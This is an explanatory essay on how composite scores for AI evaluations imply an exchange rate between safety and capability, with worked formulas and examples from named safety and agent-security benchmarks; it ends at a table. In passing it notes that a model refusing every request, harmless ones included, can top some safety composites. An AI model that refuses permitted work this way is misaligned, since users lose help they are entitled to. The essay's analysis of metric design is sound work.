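# The exchange rate between safety and capability implied by composite evaluation scores

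## What a composite score trades, and how to read the rate from its formula

A composite score is a single number that evaluators compute from several separate measurements of a system. International agencies rank countries with such scores, and many tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use them too. In these tests, evaluators measure how well a system performs its tasks and how often it does harm, then combine the results with a formula. The harm may be an unsafe answer, a breach of policy, a collision in a driving simulator or a false statement made with confidence. Because the score combines both measurements, a system can offset more harm with better performance, or weaker performance with less harm. The formula determines how much performance offsets a given amount of harm, but usually no one states that rate.

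Two imaginary models, A and B, are scored from 0 to 100 on capability (C), which measures performance, and safety (S), which measures how well they avoid harm. Higher is better on both. Model A has a C of 80 and an S of 90, while model B has a C of 90 and an S of 85. The harm rate, the share of test cases in which a model does the harm, is 10% for A and 15% for B. A plain average puts B ahead, 87.5 to 85. If safety counts for three quarters of the total, A leads by 87.5 to 86.25. If a model needs a safety score of at least 88 to be considered, only A qualifies.

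B is 10 capability points ahead and 5 safety points behind. The ranking under any weighted average therefore depends on whether a safety point counts for more or less than two capability points.

The same choice arises with real models. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI models connect abstract human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on a harm scale where higher is safer. A composite of the two scores would rank Opus 4.8 first unless its formula made one point on the harm scale worth more than about 7.9 points of capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 points on capability and 0.11 on the harm scale, so it ranks higher under every formula that rewards both.

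The choice of formula matters more often when the two measurements disagree more often. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compares eight models that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third on ordinary tasks, completing 53.0%, and first on safety, choosing safely in 88.0% of the risky moments at which it took a relevant action. The two models that beat it on ordinary tasks both did worse on safety, so the formula would determine which of the three ranked highest. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.239.

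### Indifference curves and the implied exchange rate

A composite score is a rule, V(C, S), that turns a capability score C and a safety score S into one number. If V rises when either score rises, many different pairs share the same value of V. With one quarter of the weight on capability and three quarters on safety, a model with C = 80 and S = 90 gets 87.5, as do models with C = 83 and S = 89 or C = 77 and S = 91. An indifference curve is the line through all pairs with the same value, on a graph with safety on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. CORE Econ's economics text *Indifference curves and the marginal rate of substitution* compares these curves to the contours on a map. Here, the composite takes the place of height above sea level.

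The implied exchange rate is the number of capability points a system can lose for each safety point it gains while its composite score stays the same. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. Deriving it from a formula takes four steps.

1. Hold S still and raise C by a small amount. V goes up by some number of composite points per capability point. Call that number ∂V/∂C; in calculus it is the partial derivative of V with respect to C.
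2. Hold C still and raise S by a small amount. The gain per safety point is ∂V/∂S.
3. Now let both change, C by ΔC and S by ΔS. The change in the composite is the sum of the two effects: ΔV ≈ (∂V/∂C) × ΔC + (∂V/∂S) × ΔS. The approximation becomes exact as the changes shrink.
4. A system that stays on its indifference curve has ΔV = 0, so the two effects cancel. Rearranging gives

   −ΔC / ΔS = (∂V/∂S) ÷ (∂V/∂C).

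The left side is the rate, the capability lost per safety point gained. The right side comes from the formula. For V = 0.25C + 0.75S, the two derivatives are 0.25 and 0.75, so the rate is 3. A model can complete three fewer tasks in a hundred for each harmful case in a hundred that it avoids and keep the same score. For the plain average, the rate is 1. Models A and B tie at a rate of 2, which lies between these two rates, so the two formulas rank them in opposite orders.

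The exchange rate can vary from point to point. In CORE Econ's running example, a student named Alexei cares about exam marks and free time. He is equally content with 15 hours of free time a day and a mark of 84, 16 hours and 75, 19 hours and 54, or 20 hours and 50, so his sixteenth hour is worth 9 marks to him and his twentieth only 4. Among evaluation formulas, a weighted sum has one rate for all systems, while products and rules that give a task no credit after a violation have rates that depend on the system's scores. When the rate varies, the ranking of two models some distance apart depends on the average rate between them. A beats B if the indifference curve through B falls by more than 10 capability points between S = 85 and S = 90.

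Rescaling the composite itself does not change the exchange rate. Multiplying 0.25C + 0.75S by four gives C + 3S, which produces larger scores but the same ranking and the same rate of 3. Squaring a positive composite or taking its logarithm also preserves the ranking and the rate, because each multiplies both derivatives by a common factor that cancels in the ratio. Readers therefore cannot recover the rate from the gaps between published composite scores alone. They need the formula, and also the component scores if the rate varies.

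### Weights, exchange rates and the frontier

A weight is the number by which a formula multiplies a component. People often read it as a measure of the component's importance. In *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, Munda and Nardo (2005) quote OECD guidance that builders of country indices should give greater weight to components they consider more significant. They object that in a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights can only be a rate of substitution. That rate changes with the units of measurement, while importance is a property of the thing being measured.

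*Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a small example of how weights differ from exchange rates. An analyst rescales income from a range of 0 to 100,000 euros, and health from a range of 0 to 100, so that each runs from 0 to 1, then averages them with equal weights. One point of health then moves the index as much as 1,000 euros of income, so the exchange rate is 1,000 euros per point. If the analyst had set the top of the income range at 200,000 euros, the weights would still be equal, but the rate would be 2,000 euros per point.

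The weights in a composite score and the exchange rate they imply express, accurately or not, how much capability the scorer would give up for a point of safety. The Pareto frontier depends instead on what developers can build. It consists of the systems that no other system beats on one measure without losing on another, and its slope is the capability that developers must currently sacrifice for the next point of safety. AI researchers call such losses the "safety tax" or "alignment tax", which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data.

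Measured slopes vary a good deal. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports on a method for steering reasoning models away from unsafe output. With this method, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B lost 1.8 points of average accuracy on three general benchmarks, while its count of unsafe outputs fell by 40.8%, averaged over two safety tests. Because the fall is relative, the slope depends on what share of outputs was unsafe beforehand. If it was 20%, the method removed about 8 points of harm, with a loss of 0.2 capability points for each. If it was only 5%, the method removed about 2 points, with a loss of 0.9 for each. In the same experiments, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost more capability for its safety gains.

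Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, traced something closer to a whole curve. He trained four small open-weight models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks, such as updating a patient's medication when the request omits the dose. A second AI model graded safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Across all the training set-ups, changes in safety and helpfulness fell along one downward line, which accounted for 77% of the variation. The line shows how far this training method reached, but the true frontier lies beyond it. GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures, and an agent that gathers information before it acts can typically earn full marks on both.

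Better training methods can also move the frontier between safety and capability. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a training method that aims to preserve general capability during safety training. If such methods succeed, models will lose less capability for each point of safety they gain. That gives the scorer no reason to lower the value of safety relative to capability in the formula, because the capability lost to gain a safety point doesn't determine how much that point is worth.

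### How the rate steers development

The two slopes meet when a developer tries to maximise the score. Suppose the next safety point costs 1 capability point and the composite has an implied rate of 2. Buying that safety point raises the composite, so the developer buys it, and then the next one. Typically the easy gains come first and the price climbs. The developer stops when a further safety point costs exactly 2 capability points, because beyond that each purchase lowers the score. On a graph, the frontier and an indifference curve touch at this point without crossing. CORE Econ's *Optimal allocation of free time* derives the condition by substituting the frontier into the utility function and setting the derivative to zero. If the frontier is C = F(S), the same step here gives

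−F′(S) = (∂V/∂S) ÷ (∂V/∂C),

with the slope of the frontier on the left and the implied exchange rate on the right.

Models A and B can serve again. Imagine that both lie on the frontier C = 98 − 0.08 × (S − 75)², for safety scores above 75. The next safety point then costs 0.16 × (S − 75) capability points. A developer who maximises a weighted sum ends up in a different place for each rate:

| Implied exchange rate | Safety score | Capability score | Harm rate |
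|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 96 | 20% |
| 1.6 | 85 (model B) | 90 | 15% |
| 2.4 | 90 (model A) | 80 | 10% |
| 3.2 | 95 | 66 | 5% |

At a rate of 2, A and B tie, and a model with S = 87.5 and C = 85.5 beats both. So the rate affects which models developers build next, as well as how existing models rank. How strongly it affects what they build also depends on their customers and the other benchmarks they consider.

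The argument also depends on the shape of the frontier, because sometimes there is hardly any trade between the two objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. In the last generation of one search, a single harness was best on both objectives, so any formula that rewarded both would have ranked it first.

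A frontier can also bulge inwards. Consider three models with capability and safety scores of 95 and 70, 80 and 80, and 70 and 95. None beats another on both measures, but the balanced model never wins under a weighted sum because it needs a rate above 1.5 to beat the capable model and a rate below 0.67 to beat the safe one. As the rate passes 1, the winner changes from the capable model to the safe one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the general result that fixed weights can find only points where a straight line touches the frontier from outside. Developers who train on a fixed weighted sum may therefore never see the balanced options.

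In one experiment, Plaut trained models directly on a composite by teaching them to prefer outputs with a higher average of safety and helpfulness, which implies an exchange rate of 1. The result fell on the same downward line. He had far fewer training examples for this set-up than for the others, so it is weak evidence about what composite objectives can achieve.

### How the idea entered machine learning

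In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) applied this economic idea to natural language processing leaderboards. They treated leaderboards and practitioners as two kinds of consumer, each with a utility function over models, and asked how far the functions differ. They argued that a leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so an improvement that leaves the order unchanged adds nothing to it, though it may help a practitioner. They also objected that leaderboards ignored the practical demands of running a model, such as its size, energy use and delay, and gave no credit for robustness, which they took to include fairness across demographic groups and resistance to adversarial inputs.

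A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone has V = C and an implied exchange rate of zero, so no gain in safety can make up for the loss of a single capability point. Because practitioners want different things, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards publish more statistics and let each user re-weight them, rather than adopt a better universal rate. To learn what a group of users values, they suggested asking how much its members would pay for an improvement, such as a cut in delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or studying which models they choose.

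A year later, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built such a leaderboard in *Dynaboard* and explicitly used the term "exchange rates" between metrics. They had no data on what users wanted, so they estimated the rates from the models on the board. They sorted the models by performance and averaged the absolute slopes between neighbouring pairs. If memory use changed by an average of half a gigabyte per point of accuracy, saving a gigabyte counted as two points. The default weights then changed this rate. Performance received half the total weight and four other metrics, including memory, received an eighth each, so saving a gigabyte was worth only half a point of accuracy in the final score.

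This procedure uses the slope between existing models, which is roughly the frontier's slope, as the scorer's exchange rate. The default rate for fairness or memory can therefore change whenever someone submits a new model, even if users' preferences stay the same. Ma and colleagues said the estimates were only a starting point for users to adjust. Still, the default reflects the trades developers have been making, which may be far from the trades anyone would want them to make.

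In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) instead base prices on the user's preferences. They define the price of an error as the amount of money at which the user would be indifferent between suffering the error and receiving the cash, and they price delays and refusals to answer similarly. The best model is the one with the lowest expected total cost. They also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, varying the prices over all possible values recovers the whole Pareto frontier, so the user's prices determine which model on the frontier is best. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models became the better choice once a mistake cost the user more than one cent, provided that delay cost nothing. With delay priced at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per mistake.

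## Weighted sums and the scales beneath them

A weighted sum, V = w_C × C + w_S × S, has the same implied exchange rate, w_S ÷ w_C, for every system. A dangerous system and a nearly harmless one can therefore give up the same amount of capability for one more safety point without lowering V. The rate is easy to read off if C and S are in their original units, but evaluators often normalise them first, rescaling each to a common range, because the units differ. One component may be a percentage of completed tasks and the other a share of successful attacks or a grade from 0 to 3.

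### The range of the tested models sets the rate

A common method is min-max scaling. The worst model in the pool gets 0 on a measure, the best gets 1, and the others fall between them in proportion. For capability the scaled score is (C − C_min) ÷ (C_max − C_min). For a harm rate H, where lower is better, the numerator runs the other way: (H_max − H) ÷ (H_max − H_min). One more point of capability then adds w_C ÷ (capability range) to the composite, and one less point of harm adds w_S ÷ (harm range). In the original units, the capability a model may lose per point of harm avoided is therefore

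(w_S ÷ w_C) × (capability range ÷ harm range).

Suppose that attack success, the share of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour that succeed, runs from 2% to 12% across the tested models, while capability runs from 40 to 90. With equal weights and ranges of 10 and 50, one percentage point of attack success is worth five points of capability. Adding a model with 52% attack success and middling capability widens the attack success range to 50. One percentage point is then worth only one point of capability, even though the weights haven't changed.

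The newcomer can also reverse the order of two models that were there before:

| Model | Capability | Attack success | Composite before | Composite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Q | 65 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

In the original pool, Q's five-point advantage on attacks is worth 25 points of capability, more than P's lead of 15. After the new model is added, the same advantage is worth only five points of capability. The new model might be an old one that no buyer would consider, or one whose safeguards somebody has removed.

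The exchange rate rises as a field gets safer and the harm range narrows. If every tested model had an attack success rate between 2% and 4%, the harm range would be 2 points and the exchange rate would be 25 points of capability per point of harm. With 400 test prompts, a measured attack success rate of 3% has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so an error of that size would change the composite score as much as about 21 points of capability.

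Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range, which gives z-scores, doesn't solve the problem, because the exchange rate then depends on the ratio of the standard deviations. When Ma and colleagues tried averaging z-scores for their leaderboard, Dynaboard, the language model T5 ranked on several tasks below a baseline that always gives the most common answer, because T5's memory use was as much of an outlier as the baseline's poor accuracy.

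Fixed endpoints fix this problem. If both scales run from 0% to 100% regardless of what the pool contains, equal weights always imply an exchange rate of one, though that rate still needs to be justified.

Transforming a metric before scaling it also changes the exchange rate. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scores how efficiently organisations spend on AI. One of its three metrics is a ratio that varies about a thousandfold, and the index takes the logarithm of that ratio before scaling it. The exchange rate is therefore constant in the logarithm, so every doubling of the ratio earns the same credit. Similarly, a weighted sum that used the logarithm of a harm rate would give as much credit for a cut from 2% to 1% as for one from 20% to 10%.

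### How benchmarks choose their weights

Equal weighting is a frequent choice, and it is less equal than it looks when components come in groups. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested 19 reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on 1,128 harmful requests. Four indicators make up a risk exposure score (RES), among them the share of the reasoning that is harmful and how practicable the answer's instructions are. Six more make up a safety awareness score (SAS), including whether the model recognised the user's intent. The overall score is

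Overall safety = 0.5 × (1 − RES + SAS).

The formula does not include capability, so it trades one kind of safety for another. Each half is a plain average, which gives a single risk indicator a weight of one eighth and a single awareness indicator a weight of one twelfth. A point on a risk indicator is therefore worth 1.5 points on an awareness indicator.

One of the awareness indicators, response complexity, rises with the length of the response and of its sentences. Three points of response complexity offset two points of graded harm in the answers. Gao and colleagues found that longer responses went with somewhat lower risk across their models (a rank correlation of −0.53 with the risk level of the answer). This correlation makes length worth studying, but it hardly justifies adding points for length to a safety score.

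The order of two closely ranked models in their results depends on the formula. Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-14B on all four risk indicators. For example, it explicitly refused 54% of the harmful requests, compared with 41% for Qwen3-14B, and its answers were less practicable. Yet Qwen3-14B ranks higher overall, by 70.98 to 69.82. Most of its advantage comes from one awareness indicator, which uses a safety classifier to estimate how far the answer neutralises the danger in the request. Qwen3-14B scored 80.5 on this indicator and Qwen3-32B scored 36.6. That gap contributes 3.7 points to the overall score, about three times the final margin.

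Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) discuss their weights at more length in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark that tests whether a robot's control software follows its rules. In one worked example, a robot looking for a mug completes its task, but one of its four actions, opening a cabinet without a supervisor's approval, is unauthorised. The benchmark groups 18 metrics into four families, which cover authorised use of capabilities, recovery from failure, safe upgrades and accountability. The composite, GovScore, is a weighted sum of the four family scores. Each metric and each family has its own weight, which gives 22 free parameters. By default, the families are weighted equally, as are the metrics within each family.

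Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated these weights against evidence. They defend equal weighting as a neutral default that favours no dimension in advance, and say that experts can define other profiles for particular uses. They add that the benchmark reports the separate scores next to the composite, so readers who dispute the weights can still interpret a ranking. They also recommend recomputing the ranking under at least three weight profiles to show readers whether the choice of weights is critical.

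The claim of neutrality is the weakest of these. The families contain three, four, five and six metrics, so the weight of a single metric runs from 1/12 down to 1/24. Cutting the rate of unauthorised actions by one point raises the score as much as a two-point gain in accuracy at assigning blame afterwards. If the designers added a fourth metric to the first family, the existing three would each lose a quarter of their weight. An equally weighted average is also in some tension with the benchmark's own scoring principle that bad events should be "penalized, not averaged away", because it lets a good audit trail offset unauthorised actions.

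Reporting the separate scores is a sound defence. The third proposal is a useful test, which Qin and colleagues ran on four simulated robot controllers in 125 household scenarios. The ranking was the same under all three profiles, but the test was easy because the controllers' relative performance varied little across families. The winner had the highest score in three families and trailed by 0.003 in the fourth, where all four controllers scored above 0.99. Only the second and third controllers could plausibly have swapped places. With equal weights on authorised use and upgrades, that would have required an accountability weight more than six times as large as either.

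The sharper disagreement was with task success, which GovScore leaves out. The winning controller scored 94.4 on governance and completed 69.6% of its tasks, while the runner-up scored 72.3 and completed 89.6%. A composite of the two measures would rank the winner first only if a governance point were worth more than about 0.9 percentage points of task success, so a plain average would narrowly put it first.

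Some index builders choose not to fix any weights. Wong and colleagues use "benefit of the doubt" scoring, which gives each organisation the weights that maximise its score, provided that no organisation would score above one under the same weights. Seven of their 39 organisations reached a perfect score, several with nearly all their weight on one metric. Applied to AI models, the method would in effect give each model its own exchange rate between safety and capability, and the most capable model in the pool would receive a perfect score with no weight on safety.

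### Counting one thing twice

When several components measure the same behaviour, their weights add up. If a composite score gives equal weight to three tests of one kind of refusal and one test of capability, the nominal exchange rate between any two tests is one. But a model that improves its refusals gains on all three refusal tests, so the effective rate between refusal and capability is three.

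*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports a case in which the overlap is nearly complete. Pal tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests, first plainly worded and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model to bypass its safeguards. An appendix combines the results into one score with four parts: attack success on the wrapped requests, the share of incoherent replies, the rise in attack success from plain to wrapped requests, and the gap in attack success between two categories of harm. Pal scales each part relative to the twelve models, so the best model on each part always gets 100. He combines the parts with a geometric mean, but the scaling and the overlap would affect a sum too.

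Attack success on wrapped requests and the rise from plain to wrapped correlate at 0.996, because the rise is the wrapped rate minus the plain rate, and the plain rates were mostly small (1.8% to 16.8%) while the wrapped rates ran from 9.4% to 70.8%. Pal warns that the composite therefore counts attack success twice, and presents the score as a description of each model's profile rather than a calibrated metric.

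In a simple average of the same parts without the rise, one point of attack success on wrapped requests would count as much as half a point of incoherent replies, because scores in the pool are spread twice as widely on attack success as on incoherence. Including the rise, with the plain rate held fixed, more than doubles this to 1.09 points.

Highly correlated measures do not always need correcting, because separate harms can occur together and both deserve to count, as injuries and deaths do in road accidents. Pal's composite is flawed because it counts the same successful attacks twice. SafeRBench is a harder case, in which the share of harmful reasoning correlates at about 0.92 with the risk level of the final answer. Someone who thinks harmful reasoning does damage of its own, for instance because users can read it, has grounds to count both, unlike someone who cares about it only as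 a sign of a harmful answer. Checking correlations can identify the pairs that need such an argument. Wong and colleagues checked theirs before applying equal weights and found that all were below the customary warning level of 0.7.

### Components that point in opposite directions

A higher value of each component in a composite should be better, other things being equal. Pal's measure of the rise in compliance from plain to wrapped requests fails this test. If two models are equally weak against jailbreaks, but one also complies with more plainly worded harmful requests, that model shows the smaller rise and gets the better sub-score even though it is more dangerous.

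Whole benchmarks can also pull against each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items between them. Item response theory comes from human testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards is then

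P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

They fitted this to each benchmark separately and compared the resulting abilities across the 134 models with complete scores. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between models. One factor explained only 47%, so no single safety ability emerged.

Safety benchmarks can reward opposite ends of refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two lie between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

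Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then examined what happens when evaluators average such benchmarks. For each of seven composites, they computed the mean correlation between its member benchmarks. They also measured recovery, which is how well 25 items, chosen adaptively for each model, reproduced the full composite's ranking of models held out of the fitting. They then reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard and repeated the analysis.

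| Composite | Mean correlation of members | Recovery from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| Three refusal benchmarks, as published | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Changing the sign of one benchmark turned a muddled composite score into the most recoverable of the seven. Across the seven composites, agreement in sign and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.93. With 25 randomly chosen items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard in the composite of all eight benchmarks raised recovery from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the tested item-selection methods produced.

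Recovery shows that a composite measures one thing consistently, but not that more of that thing is desirable. The reversed composite measures strictness very well, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the top score. The original composite is harder to estimate because it combines two goods that conflict. It is still the better starting point for ranking models by merit, though the difficulty is then in choosing the weights.

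Those weights imply an exchange rate. In the original average of three, making a model stricter raises its score on two benchmarks and lowers it on one. The average rises as long as a one-point gain on both harm benchmarks comes with a loss of less than two points on OR-Bench-Hard. Among all eight benchmarks, five reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless ones, so the ratio could be as high as five to one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object more generally that an unweighted average gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure, and that a model can raise its score by refusing indiscriminately. They recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any aggregate.

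An evaluator cannot tell from a negative correlation alone whether a component has the wrong sign or the trade-off is real. In the index by Wong and colleagues, every metric is oriented correctly by construction, yet two of them correlate at −0.41 across organisations, and reversing the sign of either would reward waste.

### Dynascore: a rate estimated from the models themselves

The rates in the composites above come from the designer's choice of weights and the range of scores in the pool. Dynascore, the composite that ranks models on Dynaboard, estimates the rates first and then applies the weights. Ma and colleagues built it in five steps.

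1. Turn every cost into a good, something of which a user always wants more. Memory used becomes memory saved, which is 16 gigabytes minus the amount used. Speed, fairness and robustness are goods already.
2. Assume that each metric trades only against performance, and that all the submitted models lie on one indifference curve.
3. Average the slopes between neighbouring models, dropping their signs, as explained earlier. The result is the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS), the amount of the metric that goes with one point of performance.
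4. Divide each model's value on the metric by the AMRS, which converts it into points of performance.
5. Take the weighted average: Dynascore = Σ w_M × M ÷ AMRS(M), where M runs over the metrics and the AMRS of performance itself is 1.

Performance gets half the weight by default. Ma and colleagues explain that if all five metrics had the same weight, degenerate models would do well because they are fast and need almost no memory.

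A user who could pick any point on the frontier would stop where its slope equalled their own exchange rate. If every model on the board were chosen by such a user, the slopes between models would indicate something about the trade-offs users accept. But researchers built the models on Dynaboard, in what Ma and colleagues describe as a culture in which accuracy is all that counts. Accordingly, although Ma and colleagues set out to find the rate at which users would trade, they describe the result as the rate at which model creators do.

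Assuming a single indifference curve is also awkward, because models on one curve are equally good and there would be nothing to rank. Because step 3 drops the sign, the procedure treats a model that beats its neighbour on both measures as if it had gained on one by sacrificing the same amount of the other. On the sentiment analysis task, this happened with fairness in four of the six neighbouring pairs.

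The published results are detailed enough to recompute the rates, and for the leading model on two tasks, the recomputed scores are within a point of the published ones. The closest metric to a safety measure is the fairness metric, which measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when someone swaps the names or gendered words in a text. With the default weights applied, a point of fairness was worth about 0.47 points of performance in sentiment analysis and about 0.05 in question answering. Users are unlikely to care nine times as much about fairness in one task as in the other.

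A near-tie accounts for much of the difference. In question answering, the two best models, DeBERTa and ELECTRA-large, were 0.18 points apart on performance and 4.8 apart on fairness, which gives a slope of 27 fairness points per performance point. The other six pairs averaged 0.9. Without that one pair, a point of fairness would have been worth five times as much performance. Ma and colleagues ignore performance differences below a tiny threshold, but concede that one could argue for a higher threshold because many datasets are too small for slight gains to be statistically significant.

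These rates determine rankings. In sentiment analysis, an older classifier called FastText scored 53.3 on performance, but it ranked below a baseline that scored 35.9 by giving the same answer to every text. Because the baseline's answer never changes when a name or a spelling does, it had perfect fairness and robustness scores. FastText's lower fairness score was equivalent to losing about 10 points of performance, and its lower robustness score to losing about 8, which together slightly exceeded its 17.4-point lead. At the rates from question answering, FastText would have ranked higher by a wide margin. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly safe by some measures.

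A method that derives exchange rates from existing models would tend to undervalue safety if developers had neglected it. Models of similar capability would then differ widely in their harm rates, which would make the slopes large and a point of safety worth very little capability. The leaderboard would therefore give developers less reason to make their models safer.

Ma and colleagues' main defence is that users can set the weights themselves. Like Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, they argue that no single ranking suits everyone, so Dynaboard lets users adjust the weights with sliders and updates the ranking at once. A unit of a metric is then worth (w_M ÷ w_perf) ÷ AMRS points of performance, where w_perf is the weight on performance. In the earlier memory example, a gigabyte counts for two points instead of half a point once the user weights memory and performance equally. The estimated rate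 therefore matters less to users who know what trade-off they want, but they need to know the AMRS to set the sliders correctly, and it changes when new models arrive. Ma and colleagues therefore advise anyone who quotes a Dynascore to give the dataset, the weights and the date.

Letting users set the weights with sliders also has limits. The paper's example of a poorly served user is an engineer who wants the smallest and fastest model that reaches 80% accuracy. No fixed set of weights can reproduce that threshold in general, because a weighted sum always lets enough speed make up for 79% accuracy, or even 40%. The case for personal weights is also strongest where the user is the one affected, as with memory and delay. Unfair or harmful output often affects other people, who don't set the weights.

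## Products, geometric means and harmonic means

With a weighted sum, a model that does harm in every test case can still get a respectable score if it is capable enough. Many evaluators prevent this by multiplying the component scores or taking their geometric or harmonic mean, so that a zero on either measure makes the composite zero. Some driving benchmarks also multiply the score by a penalty factor for each collision. Under all these formulas, the implied exchange rate depends on the model's scores.

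### Deriving the rates

For the product, V = C × S, one more point of capability adds S to the composite and one more point of safety adds C. The exchange rate is therefore C ÷ S points of capability per point of safety. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it gives the same ranking and the same rate. With weights as exponents, V = C^(w_C) × S^(w_S), and the rate becomes (w_S ÷ w_C) × (C ÷ S).

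The harmonic mean of capability C and safety S is 2CS ÷ (C + S). Its derivative is 2S² ÷ (C + S)² with respect to capability and 2C² ÷ (C + S)² with respect to safety. Dividing the second by the first gives an exchange rate of (C ÷ S)².

These formulas and the plain average all belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((C^p + S^p) ÷ 2)^(1/p).

Both derivatives of M_p share a common factor, which cancels in the ratio and leaves S^(p−1) ÷ C^(p−1). The rate is therefore

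(C ÷ S)^(1−p).

Setting p = 1 gives the plain average and p = −1 the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0.

| Formula | p | Rate | At C = 90, S = 60 | At C = 80, S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product or geometric mean | 0 | C ÷ S | 1.5 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | (C ÷ S)² | 2.25 | 16 |

As p falls further, the power mean approaches the lower of the two scores, and the effect of raising the higher score approaches zero.

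The rates in the table hold for small changes. Under the harmonic mean, raising safety a full point, from 20 to 21, offsets a fall in capability from 80 to 67.2. That is 12.8 points rather than 16, because the rate drops as the two scores move closer together.

When a model's safety score is higher than its capability score, the rates fall below 1. In the comparison of phone agents described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks and chose safely in 88.0% of risky moments. At those scores, a safety point is worth 0.60 capability points under the product and 0.36 under the harmonic mean. Both formulas therefore give safety less weight than a plain average does for a model like this one, even if an evaluator adopts them to be stricter about safety.

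Changing a component's units multiplies every composite by the same number, so it doesn't affect how the product ranks models, but moving the component's zero does. A safety grade of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, which doubles the exchange rate. Min-max scaling sets the zero at the score of the worst model in the pool. In the geometric mean that Pal computed for twelve models, any sub-score of 0 makes the composite 0, as happened to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Adding a model that did worse on the same measures would raise Qwen2.5-0.5B's composite above 0 without any change in its behaviour.

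### The argument from balance

Evaluators usually choose these formulas because they penalize imbalance. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to decide when to look up safety rules. They score the models with the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests handled safely, the share of harmless but sensitive requests answered, and average accuracy on five reasoning tests. They argue that a high value on one measure can mask a poor one in an arithmetic mean, whereas a harmonic mean is high only if every component is. The United Nations Development Programme gave a similar reason when it moved its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010.

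Wang and colleagues compare six methods on models of three sizes, and a plain average of the same three figures ranks the methods in the same order as their composite score at every size. But the exchange rates differ a good deal. At the smallest size, a model trained with an older method, SafeChain, handled 65.8% of harmful requests safely, and a safety point was worth 1.41 points of reasoning accuracy. For the model trained with the new method, which handled 98.9% safely, it was worth only 0.64.

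The drawback of penalizing imbalance is that a safety gain counts for less the safer a model already is. For a model with a capability score of 80, the product makes one more safety point worth 4 capability points at a safety score of 20, 1 point at 80 and 0.82 at 98. With the harmonic mean, the values are 16, 1 and 0.67. Yet each of these safety points prevents one harmful case in a hundred, and the harm prevented may be just as bad each time. The student in the earlier example valued his twentieth hour of free time less than his sixteenth because all the hours went to him. Preventing harms usually benefits different people, and each person gains as much regardless of how many others have already been spared.

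A high rate at low safety scores is reasonable because nobody can use a model that does harm most of the time. But that doesn't explain why the rate should keep falling between 90 and 99, where the model is already in use.

A score that penalizes imbalance can also penalize a system for being much safer than it is capable. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), which tests how well AI agents resist attacks, defines net resilient performance as the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and succumbs to 30% of attacks scores 56%. If completing tasks and resisting attacks were independent, this would be the share of cases in which the agent does both. On that reading, the agent gets no credit for doing only one, and being hijacked counts as no worse than failing the task.

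*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) uses the same product but counts the tasks that agents complete while under attack. *AgentAntibody* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of that figure and resistance to attack. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a defence against such attacks, adopts the first version as its main metric. It also reports enough measurements on a set of open-ended tasks to work out the other two:

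| | Undefended agent | Agent with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 55.5% | 37.1% |
| Attack success | 37.8% | 1.7% |
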